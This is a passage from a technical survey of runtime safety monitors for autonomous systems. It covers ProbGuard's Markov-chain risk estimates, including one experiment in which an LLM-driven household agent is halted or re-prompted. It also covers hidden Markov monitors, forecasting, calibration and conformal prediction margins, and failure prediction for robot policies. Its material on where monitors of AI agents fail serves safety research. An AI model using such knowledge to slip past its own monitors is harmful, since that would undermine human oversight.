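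The table gives the average lead time in seconds at three thresholds. The last row comes from separate runs in which the car broke no rule. These runs included scenes with pedestrian crossings, lane changes and stationary obstacles.

| Scenario and rule | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| 2. Red light | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
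| 3. Collision | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| 4. Red light | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| 5. Red light | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| 6. Collision | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| 7. Traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| False alarm rate on safe runs | 0% | 75% | 100% |

At a threshold of 0.3, the monitor warned before every violation and raised no false alarms. But three of the seven warnings came less than a second ahead, including a collision warning at 0.34 seconds. The warning at 0.01 seconds is useless in practice, since the monitor takes about a tenth of a second to compute its result. The 38.66-second warning requires a threshold of 0.7, and at that setting the alarm went off in every scenario, safe or dangerous, so it gave no information about which ones were dangerous.

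Scenario 3, a left turn, shows where the trade-off comes from. The learned chain gives a car moving at less than 0.5 metres per second a 47% chance of colliding when no vehicle or pedestrian with priority is ahead, and a 57% chance when a vehicle with priority is ahead. The chances of staying safe are 0.53 and 0.43. A threshold of 0.3 flags neither state, 0.5 flags only the more dangerous one, and 0.7 flags both, which probably explains why the lead time jumps from 0.34 seconds to almost 24 seconds. A 47% chance of a crash in the first state would be far too high for ordinary traffic. The chain learned that figure from a stress test, so there is no reason to expect it anywhere else.

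The experiment also included REDriver, an earlier monitor that measures how far the car's speed, distances and other signals are from breaking the rule. At its middle setting, REDriver gave no advance warning in three scenarios. At its strictest setting, it warned earlier than ProbGuard's 0.3 setting in three scenarios, later in two, and at the same time in two. Wang and colleagues do not report REDriver's false alarms, so we can't tell from these lead times alone which monitor is better.

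### Stopping a household agent or warning it

In the household experiment, GPT-4o-mini controlled a simulated robot carrying out tasks from SafeAgentBench, which tests whether such agents behave safely. ProbGuard again learned from 30 runs per task. When the estimated chance of staying safe fell below the threshold, it either halted the run or re-prompted the model by adding a warning to the text the model reads before choosing its next action.

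| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | none | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Re-prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Halting at 0.9 prevents about 38 unsafe runs in every 100 but also reduces the number of completed tasks by 49. Around 87% of runs end with neither an accident nor a finished task. Re-prompting at 0.9 prevents 27 unsafe runs and reduces the number of completed tasks by 12. It completes almost as many tasks as halting at 0.3, with half as many unsafe runs.

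The warning names the rule at risk, describes the current state using the predicates, and gives the dangerous move with its estimated probability. In one example, the robot is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on, and its chance of staying safe is 0.86. The warning is meant to make the model turn the stove off first, but ProbGuard does not force it to, and 14% of runs still end unsafely. The chain describes how the agent behaves without warnings, and ProbGuard does not update it during operation, so its estimates may be wrong just after the agent is re-prompted with a warning.

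These results show that the interventions reduced unsafe behaviour, but not how much of the reduction came from looking ahead, because the table has no row for a reactive check. Wang and colleagues do compare ProbGuard with AgentSpec, their earlier rule checker, but they report an average reduction of 12% in the text the language model processes, not a difference in safety.

### Are thirty runs enough?

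Wang and colleagues also give a statistical guarantee, of a kind known as "probably approximately correct". If $P$ is the true chance of staying safe and $\hat{P}$ is the chance computed from the learned chain, the guarantee is

$$\Pr\big(|\hat{P} - P| \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

They set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 and $\delta$ to 0.05. This means that if they repeatedly collected new sets of runs and built a chain from each, at least 95% of the chains would give an estimate within ten percentage points of the true value.

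For the driving rules, this takes between 185 and 1,016 runs. The lower figure matches a standard bound for estimating a single chance from independent runs:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2} = \frac{\ln 40}{0.02} \approx 184.4.$$

With 30 runs, the same formula guarantees only that the estimate is within 25 percentage points of the true probability. An estimate of 0.6 would be compatible with a true probability anywhere from 0.35 to 0.85, and a threshold of 0.7 lies well inside that range. The estimate may be much more accurate than this, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

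A stronger version of the guarantee relies on smoothing and covers every rule expressible in ProbGuard's logic. It needs between 530 and about 100,000 runs for household tasks. It is unattainable for driving, because small errors in the estimated chances of single moves grow into large errors in predictions about the whole trip. In the driving chains, the car stays in the same state more than 99.9% of the time, and the chance of moving to another state can be below one in 100,000 per cycle. If the chance of crashing is one in 100,000 per cycle and the chance of arriving is three in 100,000, 25% of trips end in a crash. If the chance of crashing is wrongly estimated as two in 100,000, the predicted share rises to 40%.

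Wang and colleagues therefore don't use smoothing in the driving domain, so any move absent from the 30 runs again gets a probability of zero. An event that happens in one run out of 20 has a 21% chance of being absent from 30 runs, so such a chain can easily miss a rare way of crashing. They say they wanted to find out whether the monitor is useful with little data and did not try to certify it. The simulator results support its usefulness, at least in the scenarios used to learn the chains.

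### When the present state is not enough

More runs would not correct a chain whose states leave out something important. Suppose in the four-state example the robot leaves the kitchen for one of two errands, equally often. It returns in time in 95% of cases when it fetches a package from the porch, but in only 45% when it carries in the groceries. The chain has a single "robot away" state for both errands, so it averages these to the 0.7 used above and gives both a 0.58 chance of staying safe. The true figures are 0.79 for the package and 0.38 for the groceries. A threshold of 0.7 would therefore interrupt both errands, even though the package errand's true chance is above the threshold. Lowering it to 0.5 would let both continue, even though the grocery errand's true chance is still below it.

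The stove rule has the same weakness. Its time predicate records only whether the limit has passed, so a robot that left one minute ago and one that left nine minutes ago are in the same state. The chain gives them the same risk, even though the second has almost no time left. The countdown from the driving rules would fix this, and a predicate for the type of errand would fix the other problem. But each added predicate can double the number of states, which leaves fewer past runs for estimating the risk in each one.

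The gap may be larger for a language model, because its next action can depend on anything in the conversation so far. Wang and colleagues define an agent's policy as depending on the whole history of the interaction, so the chain is an approximation. They list this among the main threats to their results, and note that the guarantee covers errors from having too few runs but not errors from badly chosen states.

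### When the monitor cannot see the state

ProbGuard also assumes that the monitor can identify the system's current state, which is not true of the landing plane described earlier. For such cases, Skurka and colleagues use a hidden Markov model, a Markov chain in which the monitor receives only noisy observations of the state. The monitor keeps a probability for each possible state, updates these probabilities after every observation, and uses them to average the risk across states.

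Suppose the household robot is on the porch and relies on a kitchen camera to tell whether the stove is on. From past runs, the robot leaves the stove on in 10% of trips. The camera reports "off" for 95% of stoves that are off, but also for 20% of stoves that are on. After one report of "off", the chance that the stove is on is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.95} \approx 2.3\%.$$

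If the stove is on, the probability of danger in the four-state chain is 42%, so the overall risk is about 1%. Earlier observations also affect this result because they changed the probabilities on the list.

The 10% in this calculation comes from counting past trips, so it may be badly wrong if the robot has made few of them. Skurka and colleagues therefore give each move a range of probabilities instead of a single value, and the monitor reports the highest risk that any combination of values within those ranges allows. If the robot leaves the stove on in 5% to 40% of trips, then after a report of "off" there is at most a 12% chance that the stove is on, and the risk is at most about 5%.

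The ranges begin almost as wide as possible and narrow with data. Suppose a range starts at 1% to 99% and counts as much as ten observations. If a move occurs on 30 of 100 visits to a state, the range becomes 27% to 36%. If it occurs on two of five visits, the range is still 14% to 79%. When new data contradict the existing range, the method gives that range less weight, so it adjusts faster.

Conformance testing narrows the ranges faster than collecting more runs at random, because most random runs go through the same common states. The program takes sequences of observations from the system and computes the lowest and highest risk possible for each under the current model. If the average gap between the two is small enough, learning stops. Otherwise, the program picks sequences with wide gaps, works out which states probably produced them, and runs the simulator from those states to collect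 new data. With unlimited data, the ranges shrink to the true probabilities, provided the model has the right states.

Skurka and colleagues tested their monitors on models of a landing plane, of two robots that must not collide, and of the board game snakes and ladders. Because they knew the true probabilities in these models, they could compare each monitor with the ideal one. In one of the two-robot problems, a model that used single values for probabilities underestimated the risk for almost half of the test sequences, usually only slightly, while the model that used ranges almost always overestimated it. The difference was larger in a problem designed to contain very rare situations, where the single-value model rated some highly dangerous sequences as nearly safe.

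Skurka and colleagues also trained two monitors that estimate risk directly from observations, without modelling the system. One uses regression, and the other uses a neural network with conformal prediction, which puts a margin around each new prediction based on errors in past cases. Both were much less accurate. The researchers suggest that the conformal monitor did badly because its designers built it for systems without randomness, so its result is weak evidence about conformal methods in general.

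In one problem, directed sampling produced an equally good monitor after exploring about two thirds as many states, but it made little difference for the smaller landing model. For the large landing models, with more than 10,000 states, every monitor was far from the ideal, and one model did not finish within the 12-hour limit.

Skurka and colleagues also tested incomplete states by hiding some of the system's variables from the learner. Accuracy generally fell. The monitor with ranges is meant never to underestimate risk, but in snakes and ladders it then underestimated some risks, although the alternatives did worse. The ranges account for uncertainty about the probabilities of known moves, but not for a missing variable.

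### Forecasting the distance to a violation

Another approach avoids dividing the world into states. Many safety rules set a limit on something measurable, such as an aircraft's distance from the centre line of a runway. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, predict that measurement directly. If the limit is 5 metres and $d_t$ is the distance from the centre line at second $t$, they define

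$$y_t = |d_t| - 5,$$

which is negative while the aircraft is within the limit. A neural network receives the recent values of $y$, the recent outputs of the component that steers the aircraft, and fixed conditions such as the cloud cover. It forecasts $y$ for each of the next three seconds, and the monitor raises an alarm if the largest of the three values is zero or more.

The network forecasts a range of values for each second instead of a single number, which makes the method adjustable. Suppose its middle forecasts for the distance are 4.1, 4.3 and 4.5 metres, and its upper forecasts, each with an estimated one-in-200 chance of being exceeded, are 4.4, 4.9 and 5.3 metres. A monitor that uses the upper forecasts raises an alarm, but one that uses the middle forecasts does not.

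Sharifi and colleagues tested four kinds of neural network on two simulated systems. One uses a camera to taxi an aircraft along a runway and must keep its heading within 5 degrees of the centre line. The other keeps a car in its lane. They had 1,996 taxiing runs, averaging 200 seconds, but only 175 short driving episodes. The Temporal Fusion Transformer gave the best balance of precision and recall.

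| Rule | Precision and recall, middle forecast | Precision and recall, upper forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft within 5 m of the line | 99% and 99% | 92% and 100% |
| Aircraft heading within 5 degrees | 80% and 62% | 31% and 93% |
| Car within 5 m of the lane centre | 88% and 63% | 61% and 99% |

The test for the aircraft's distance was easier than its almost perfect results suggest. In many runs, the steering network followed an imaginary centre line more than 5 metres from the real one. The forecasting network was also tested on the last fifth of each run after training on the earlier part of the same run. Many of its correct predictions were therefore probably made when the aircraft was already over the limit, which is easier than predicting a new violation. The network did worse on heading, where violations were rarer. Catching 93% of them meant that more than two out of three alarms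 were false.

With only three seconds of past data, none of the four networks could forecast heading violations well, but with nine seconds the best network did much better. A Markov chain that used only the present heading would have even less information. When Sharifi and colleagues extended the forecast horizon from 3 seconds to 12, the best overall score fell for both aircraft rules. The Temporal Fusion Transformer still took only about 2 milliseconds per forecast, so computing time was not the obstacle.

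## How far can a predicted risk be trusted?

In Sharifi and colleagues' experiments, the forecasting network predicts a one in 200 chance that the real value will exceed its upper forecast. The only way to confirm that figure is to count how often this happens. If it happens once in 20 times, the real risk is ten times the predicted risk.

A risk estimate is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts. Suppose that on each of 1,000 kerb approaches, the delivery robot's monitor estimates a 10% risk that the robot will end up in the road. If the monitor is calibrated, this will happen about 100 times. If it happens 300 times, the monitor underestimates the risk by a factor of three.

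Calibration alone doesn't make a monitor useful. In the 1,000 approaches counted earlier, the robot broke the rule 20 times. A monitor that gave every approach a risk of 2% would be perfectly calibrated, but it couldn't distinguish a dangerous kerb from a safe one.

### Why a network's confidence is often wrong

A network that classifies situations as safe or unsafe computes a raw score for each answer and converts the two scores into percentages. If the scores differ by $d$, the higher one becomes $1/(1+e^{-d})$, so a difference of 4 becomes 98%. This conversion does not guarantee that the network is right 98% of the time when it reports 98%.

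Training usually rewards a network for putting a higher percentage on the correct answer. After the network classifies every training example correctly, it can still improve its training result by moving its percentages closer to 100. Some of its near-certain answers on new examples then turn out to be wrong. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reports that calibration got worse even as networks made fewer classification errors.

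The choice of training data can also distort the percentages. Violations are rare, so engineers often repeat the unsafe examples until they make up half the training set. A network trained this way computes risk as if half of all cases were unsafe, even if the true share is 2%.

Temperature scaling is the most common correction. It divides all the raw scores by one number, the temperature, before converting them. With a temperature of 2, the difference of 4 becomes 2 and the 98% becomes 88%. Engineers choose the temperature using examples they kept out of training. According to *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024), it is usually above 1 because networks are commonly overconfident. Temperature scaling doesn't change which answer has the higher score, so accuracy stays the same, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes. But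 a single number can't correct a network that is overconfident in rain and underconfident in sunshine.

Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, measured the calibration of safety predictions for machines that steer by camera: a simulated racing car, a simulated cart balancing a pole, and small physical racing cars called Donkey Cars. Their networks use recent images to estimate the chance that the machine will be safe a set number of frames later. The researchers sorted these estimates into groups and compared each group's average with the share of its cases that were safe.

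For the simplest network, the correction reduced the average gap on the cart from 74 percentage points to 0.6 at 30 frames ahead. On the racing car at 180 frames, it reduced the gap from 14 points to 1. Larger gaps remained on the Donkey Cars. At 90 frames, the simplest network still had a gap of 7 points after correction, and another network improved only from 27 points to 24.

### A margin from 99 past runs

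Conformal prediction, which Skurka and colleagues tried in one of their monitors, sets its margin using the forecaster's errors on past runs, without changing the forecaster itself.

Suppose the delivery robot's monitor forecasts how much clearance the robot will leave when it passes a pedestrian. Engineers take 99 past runs that they did not use to train the forecaster, and compute an error for each:

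$$e = \text{forecast clearance} - \text{actual clearance}.$$

A positive error means that the forecast was too optimistic. The engineers accept that the final answer may be wrong in 10% of cases, and reason as follows:

1. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
2. Add the next run's error, which is still unknown, to make a list of 100. If the next run is of the same kind as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places.
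3. The chance that it is among the 90 smallest is therefore 90%.
4. It is among the 90 smallest of the 100 exactly when it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99 old errors.

If the 90th smallest past error is 0.6 metres, there is a 90% chance that the next forecast overestimates the clearance by at most 0.6 metres. A forecast of 2.0 metres becomes "at least 1.4 metres".

With $n$ past runs and a permitted error of $\alpha$, the margin is the error in place

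$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. This version is called split conformal prediction because the engineers split their data, using one part to train the forecaster and the other to set the margin. The reasoning requires nothing of the forecaster, which could be a neural network or a guess. If it is bad, the 90th smallest error might be 3 metres, and a forecast of 2.0 metres would become "at least minus 1 metre", which is correct but useless.

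The same ranking can set the threshold for an alarm on a robot arm. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses it to set how closely a camera image must resemble a reference picture.

### Covering ten steps at once

Suppose the monitor forecasts the clearance at each of the next ten steps, and the engineers want a 90% chance that all ten margins hold. The simplest method divides the permitted 10% error equally, so each margin is allowed a 1% chance of failing. The chance that at least one margin fails is then at most the sum of the ten separate chances, which is 10%.

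But at 1% the formula gives place $\lceil 100 \times 0.99 \rceil = 99$, so the margin at each step is the largest of the 99 errors, and a single unusual run can determine it. With 98 past runs the formula still gives place 99, but there are only 98 errors, so no finite margin is possible. Covering twenty steps would take at least 199 runs.

Scoring each run as a whole uses the data better. For each past run, the engineers keep only the largest overestimate among the ten steps. This again gives 99 numbers, and the 90th smallest is a margin that covers all ten steps together.

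*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) shows that a monitor's method can greatly affect the margin it needs. The monitor uses overhead camera images to judge whether a robot has kept enough space in front of it over recent steps. It doesn't forecast, but it needs a margin for the same reason a forecast does. In a simulated crossroads, for a rule covering the current step and the previous 16, a method that divided the permitted error needed a margin of 6.68, while a network that judged the whole period at once needed 0.56. The rule always held in these tests, but the first method could confirm it only 36% of the time and the second 87%.

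### Rejecting a doubtful answer

Bortolussi, Cairoli, Paoletti and others brought conformal prediction into run-time monitoring in 2019 with neural predictive monitoring. The method starts with a slow but reliable checker, such as a program that computes reachable sets. The checker labels thousands of sample states as safe or unsafe in advance, and a neural network trained to reproduce those labels replaces it during operation.

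The network makes mistakes that the checker would not, so the method tests both possible answers for each new state. Suppose the network gives "safe" a probability of 70% and "unsafe" 30%. Each answer's strangeness score is one minus its probability, so "safe" scores 0.3 and "unsafe" scores 0.7. The monitor compares these with the scores of the correct answers in 99 past cases. If 20 of those scores were above 0.3, "safe" is plausible. If only three were above 0.7, "unsafe" would be among the strangest 4% of cases, counting the new one, and the monitor rules it out because the permitted error is 10%.

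If 14 past cases had scored above 0.7, both answers would remain plausible. In some cases, neither answer is plausible. Cairoli and colleagues treat a prediction as reliable only when exactly one answer remains, and use the other two results, both answers or neither, to decide which predictions to reject. After rejecting a prediction, the machine could slow down or start its fail-safe trajectory.

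*Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability* (2021) extends the method to monitors that receive only incomplete measurements of the state. *Conformal Quantitative Predictive Monitoring of STL Requirements for Stochastic Processes* (Cairoli, Paoletti and Bortolussi, 2022) extends it to systems with random behaviour and predicts a range for how well the system will satisfy a rule. STL, or signal temporal logic, is a language for rules about measurements over time, such as "stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds". Each rule has a robustness value, which is positive if the rule holds and negative if it fails. For the altitude rule, this value is the lowest altitude in the two seconds minus 750.

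The network in that method learns one rule, so a new rule needs more training. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, avoided this by training a network to forecast the machine's movements instead. They compute the forecast path's robustness for whichever rule they need and subtract a conformal margin. If the forecast robustness is 50 metres and the margin is 30, the real value should be at least 20, and the monitor reports that the rule will hold.

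### Promised and achieved coverage

Lindemann and colleagues tested this in two simulators, with a permitted error of 5%. In the first, an F-16 fighter manoeuvred to avoid the ground, starting from random speeds, angles and altitudes. At a fixed moment in each run, the network used the altitudes so far to forecast the next 200 steps, or two seconds. In the second, a car drove through a long left-hand bend under one of two neural-network controllers. One rule limited its distance from the lane centre. The other required it to return towards the centre within five seconds of straying and stay there for five more.

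The margins were set using 5,680 past runs of the aircraft and 200 of each car controller, and each was then tested on 100 new runs. Coverage is the share of new runs in which the forecast was too optimistic by no more than the margin.

| Test | Promised coverage | Achieved coverage | Runs wrongly reported as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16, altitude | 95% | 96% | 0 of 100 |
| Car, controller 1, distance | 95% | 95% | 1 of 100 |
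| Car, controller 2, distance | 95% | 95% | 0 of 100 |
| Car, controller 1, return to centre | 95% | 98% | 1 of 100 |
| Car, controller 2, return to centre | 95% | 92% | 2 of 100 |

The 92% is not evidence against the method, because a margin with exactly 95% coverage would succeed in 92 or fewer of 100 runs about one time in eight. The last column is lower than the number of failed margins because a run can stay safe even when its forecast is too optimistic by more than the margin.

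For the aircraft, Lindemann and colleagues also tried dividing the 5% among the 200 steps. This requires at least 3,999 past runs, and even with 5,680 the formula gives the largest error at every step. This method produced no wrong "safe" reports either, but its estimates were more cautious. Its advantage is that it shows which part of a rule is likely to fail. They had too few runs to try it for the car.

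Mao and colleagues also put conformal margins around their corrected probabilities. They promised 95% coverage and achieved 96.2% for the racing car, 96.1% for the cart and 98.5% for the Donkey Cars. The racing car's margin averaged 9 percentage points, so an estimated 80% chance of staying on the track became a range of 71% to 89%. But the margin applies to the average of a group of cases with similar estimates, and an average can be wrong for every case in the group, as it was for the household robot's two errands.

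### An average can hide the dangerous cases

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage on average over all runs. Suppose a car drives straight on at a junction nine times out of ten and turns right otherwise. If the margin around the predicted path holds in 98% of the runs straight on but only 20% of the right turns, overall coverage is $0.9 \times 0.98 + 0.1 \times 0.20$, or about 90%. This meets a 90% guarantee even though the margin fails in 80% of right turns.

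Hoxha and colleagues' results on real traffic show the same effect. They set their margins using 1,066 recorded scenes from Waymo, the driverless-car company, and tested them on 567 others. They promised 90% coverage and achieved it for every rule. One safety-critical rule held at 96% of moments. The monitor confirmed this rule at 85% of moments, and 98.5% of those confirmations were correct. But the monitor also confirmed the rule at 32% of the moments when the traffic was breaking it.

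One remedy is to compute a separate margin for each kind of case. In neural predictive monitoring, Cairoli and colleagues can compare a possible "unsafe" answer only with past cases that really were unsafe. The guarantee then holds for unsafe states as a group, but this requires more data. To limit the error among unsafe cases to 1%, the engineers need at least 99 unsafe cases. The delivery robot breaks its rule in 2% of approaches, so they would have to record about 5,000 approaches to get that many.

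*Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2025) presents GenQPM, a monitor that predicts a separate robustness range for each manoeuvre a vehicle might make. A generative network trained on past runs produces many possible continuations of the present scene, and a classifier sorts them into left turns, right turns and driving straight on. GenQPM then computes the range for each manoeuvre and adjusts it using errors from past runs of the same manoeuvre. It might find that both turns are safe but driving straight on breaks a rule, which is more useful than one wide range for all three.

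If the classifier is a trained network, it may put some left turns in the wrong group, and coverage for real left turns can then fall below the guaranteed level. The guarantee also holds only on average within each manoeuvre, so coverage can be too low for right turns on ice even when it is high enough across all right turns. Engineers can keep dividing the cases into smaller groups, but each new group needs its own past runs.

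The guaranteed 90% coverage is an average over all the sets of 99 calibration runs that the engineers might have collected. The true coverage of the margin from any one set depends partly on chance, and is typically about three percentage points above or below 90%.

A margin that holds for one forecast may not hold for a whole run. Lindemann and colleagues made one forecast per run, at a fixed moment, but a monitor that makes ten forecasts a second has many more chances to be wrong. Hoxha and colleagues therefore also computed margins that hold at all moments of a run simultaneously. In the crossroads example, this raised the margin from 0.56 to 5.61. On the Waymo rule, it removed all the wrong confirmations, but the monitor could then confirm the rule at only 52% of moments.

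### When new cases stop resembling old ones

Step 2 of the derivation assumes that the next run's error is equally likely to take any place in the list, which statisticians call exchangeability. This holds if all 100 runs are independent and come from the same conditions. If the engineers recorded the 99 runs on dry afternoons and the next run is on a wet night, the new error is more likely to be near the top of the list, and the margin may fail far more often than one time in ten. ProbGuard's statistical guarantee has the same weakness.

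Exchangeability can fail even when the weather stays the same. Cairoli and colleagues point out that successive moments of one run are not exchangeable, because each depends on the one before. So ten thousand moments from a single trip are a poor substitute for many separate trips.

Mao and colleagues tested a network that classifies whether an image shows a racing car in a safe position. On normal images, it misclassified 0.4% of unsafe positions as safe. They then tested it on another network's forecasts of what the camera would show next, choosing forecasts that differed strongly from real images. On these, it misclassified 53% of unsafe positions as safe. A monitor that forecasts images and then classifies them can therefore create the unfamiliar inputs that lead to such errors.

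### How a monitor changes its own evidence

A monitor that can apply the brakes creates a similar problem because it changes the robot's behaviour. The engineers set the margin for prediction error using runs without interventions. Until the monitor first intervenes in a new run, the robot behaves as it did in those runs, so the margin still applies if nothing else has changed. After the monitor brakes, the robot may be standing in the middle of the pavement with pedestrians walking around it. If it never stopped there in the earlier runs, the engineers had no prediction errors from that situation to use when they set the margin.

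Interventions also hide what would have happened without them. In the 1,000 kerb approaches with the alarm disconnected, 18 of the 67 alarms came before a violation, and two violations came without an alarm. Suppose the engineers now connect the alarm to the brakes, the brakes always work, and the next 1,000 approaches are otherwise the same. In the new log, none of the 67 alarms is followed by a violation, and the only violations are the two that came without an alarm.

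If the engineers recalibrate the monitor on this log, the situations that used to trigger alarms will look completely safe, so the monitor will stop raising alarms there and the 18 violations will return. Leaving out the 67 interrupted approaches doesn't help, because the remaining 933 contain no information about the most dangerous kerbs.

In a simulator, the engineers can replay each interrupted approach without the monitor braking and see how it ends. On a real street, they could do this only by letting some dangerous approaches continue. They could instead collect runs with the monitor switched on and forecast how the robot and monitor will behave together. That forecast is valid only until they change the margin, because the monitor then brakes at different moments and the old runs no longer describe the combined system.

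### Margins for changing conditions

A wider margin can allow for a limited change in conditions. If the change alters the chance of any outcome by at most 4 percentage points, a margin that covered 94% of the old runs will cover at least 90% of the new ones. With 99 past runs, the engineers would use the 94th smallest error instead of the 90th. If the change could be as large as 10 points, no finite margin would guarantee 90% coverage. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) addresses such changes for rules in signal temporal logic, and Hoxha and colleagues suggest such methods for differences in region or weather. But the engineers must still set a limit on the change in advance, and they can't learn from dry-weather runs how different a wet night will be.

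When a new road user, such as a pedestrian, approaches the junction, GenQPM generates possible movements for them and recomputes its past errors with these included. This restores the guarantee only if the generated movements resemble real ones.

Mao and colleagues adapt the network instead of the margin. During operation, their method makes several altered copies of each image, for example by rotating it or changing the contrast, and adjusts the network until it gives a confident and consistent answer for all of them. On the unfamiliar racing-car images, this reduced the share of unsafe positions that the network classified as safe from 53% to 7%. For the cart, the share fell less, from 22% to 17%. The method works without labels, so it can't detect when the network is consistently wrong.

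Adaptive conformal prediction makes no assumption about how conditions change. In one simple version, the delivery robot's monitor checks each forecast against what actually happened. If the margin failed, the monitor widens it by 9 centimetres. If the margin held, the monitor narrows it by 1 centimetre. After 1,000 forecasts with $m$ failures, the margin has changed by

$$9m - (1000 - m) = 10m - 1000 \text{ centimetres}.$$

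If the margin ends at its original width, there were exactly 100 failures, or 10%. If it ends half a metre wider, there were 105, or 10.5%. The failure rate over a long period must therefore be close to 10%, as long as the margin neither grows nor shrinks without limit.

This guarantee applies to the long-run average, so failures may still cluster. If the pavement turns icy and every forecast suddenly becomes 45 centimetres too optimistic, a margin that was only just wide enough has to fail five times before it is wide enough again. The correction is also late, because the monitor can't check a two-second forecast until two seconds have passed. By then it has made about 20 more forecasts with the old margin.

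The adaptive version also depends on data about what would have happened without an intervention. When the robot brakes at an alarm, it usually keeps plenty of clearance, so the monitor records that the margin held and narrows it by another centimetre.

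## Can a learned robot policy's failure be seen before it happens?

Some robot policies produce a partial forecast of their own behavior as a by-product of choosing actions. To train one, people steer the robot through a task many times, and a neural network learns to produce similar movements from the camera images. Many of these networks output an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements, instead of a single command. The robot carries out the first part of the chunk, takes new images and computes another chunk.

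Suppose a robot arm receives 20 commands a second and its policy outputs 16 at a time, so each chunk covers 0.8 seconds. If the arm carries out eight commands before the policy plans again, a monitor can read the next 0.4 seconds of commands in advance, plus a provisional version of the following 0.4 seconds, which the next chunk will replace.

That reveals little about whether the task will succeed. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that in one set of simulated tasks, failed placements became apparent after 22 seconds on average, long after the first chunk had ended. A chunk also contains movements but not their effects, so the command to close the gripper is the same whether the mug is between the fingers or a centimetre to the left. Many of these policies are also generative,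 meaning they draw each chunk at random from a range of plausible ones, so a second chunk drawn from the same images might pass an obstacle on the other side.

Failure here means not completing the task, which is broader than breaking a safety rule. Such failures are common. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are policies that also take a written instruction, so they can attempt tasks they were not trained on. *SAFE* (2025) reports VLA success rates of 80–90% on familiar tasks and 30–60% on unfamiliar ones.

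### Plans that keep changing

A robot that is coping with its task usually keeps to its plan, while one in trouble may revise it every time it looks. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, built a monitor called Sentinel partly on this idea. Two single chunks can differ by chance, so Sentinel draws a whole batch of chunks each time the robot plans. It then measures how far the new batch differs from the previous one over the period both cover. If the robot plans every $k$ steps and has planned again $j$ times, the score is

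$$\eta = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} D(\bar\pi_{ik}, \tilde\pi_{(i+1)k}),$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the old batch, $\tilde\pi$ the new one and $D$ a statistical distance between them. The monitor raises an alarm when the total passes a level that 95% of past successful runs stayed below. Agia and colleagues call this part of Sentinel STAC.

In a simulated task where two robots close a box of unfamiliar size, STAC flagged 99% of failures and wrongly flagged 7% of successes. But it flagged only 44% of steady failures, in which the policy stalled or drifted away. Sentinel therefore combines STAC with a vision-language model that checks video for whether the robot is making progress. On a real robot pushing a chair, the combination flagged all 10 failed runs and one of 10 successful ones.

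In the chair test, the alarm came an average of 9.6 seconds after the start. This is not a lead time, which is the time between the alarm and the failure. Agia and colleagues state that their method detects failures as they occur and does not aim to predict them.

A running total can also raise an alarm just because a run is long. Suppose each new plan adds about 1 to the total and successful runs finish within 30 plans. A robot still going after 40 plans will cross the threshold even if its plans are no more erratic than usual. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, conclude that cumulative scores identify failed runs mainly by their length. On a task of pushing a T-shaped block, Agia and colleagues reported a balanced accuracy above 90% for STAC. (Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of successful runs that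 raise no alarm.) Römer and colleagues got 71% on the same task data when they summed only recent scores. They also chose thresholds differently, so length may not account for the whole drop.

### Unfamiliar scenes and scattered plans

FIPER, a monitor developed by Römer and colleagues, raises an alarm only when the camera images are unfamiliar and the policy's sampled plans are also scattered. It needs no examples of failure, which is useful because collecting them can damage a robot.

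To measure unfamiliarity, FIPER uses two small networks that receive the policy's internal summary of the images. The first network has random weights that never change. The second learns to reproduce the first one's outputs on images from successful runs. The score for a recent set of images $O_t$ is the gap between the two outputs:

$$s_{\text{scene}}(O_t) = \lVert f(O_t) - g(O_t) \rVert,$$

where $g$ is the fixed network and $f$ the trained one. On familiar scenes the gap is small. On new ones it tends to be large, because $f$ had no practice at matching $g$ there.

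For the second signal, FIPER draws $B$ chunks of $H$ movements each and adds up how scattered they are at every future step:

$$s_{\text{plan}} = \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} \hat{E}\big(a^{(1)}_{t+i}, \ldots, a^{(B)}_{t+i}\big).$$

Here $\hat{E}$ is the entropy, computed by sorting the sampled positions into bins. It is low when the samples fall into a few bins and high when they spread over many. Variance would be misleading. Suppose five of ten samples place the gripper 10 centimetres left of an obstacle and five place it 10 centimetres right. The policy has two clear plans, but the variance is 100 square centimetres. If the ten samples were spread evenly between 9 centimetres left and 9 centimetres right, the variance would be only 33. Entropy is correctly lower for the two clear plans (0.69) than for the even spread (2.30, with one sample per bin).

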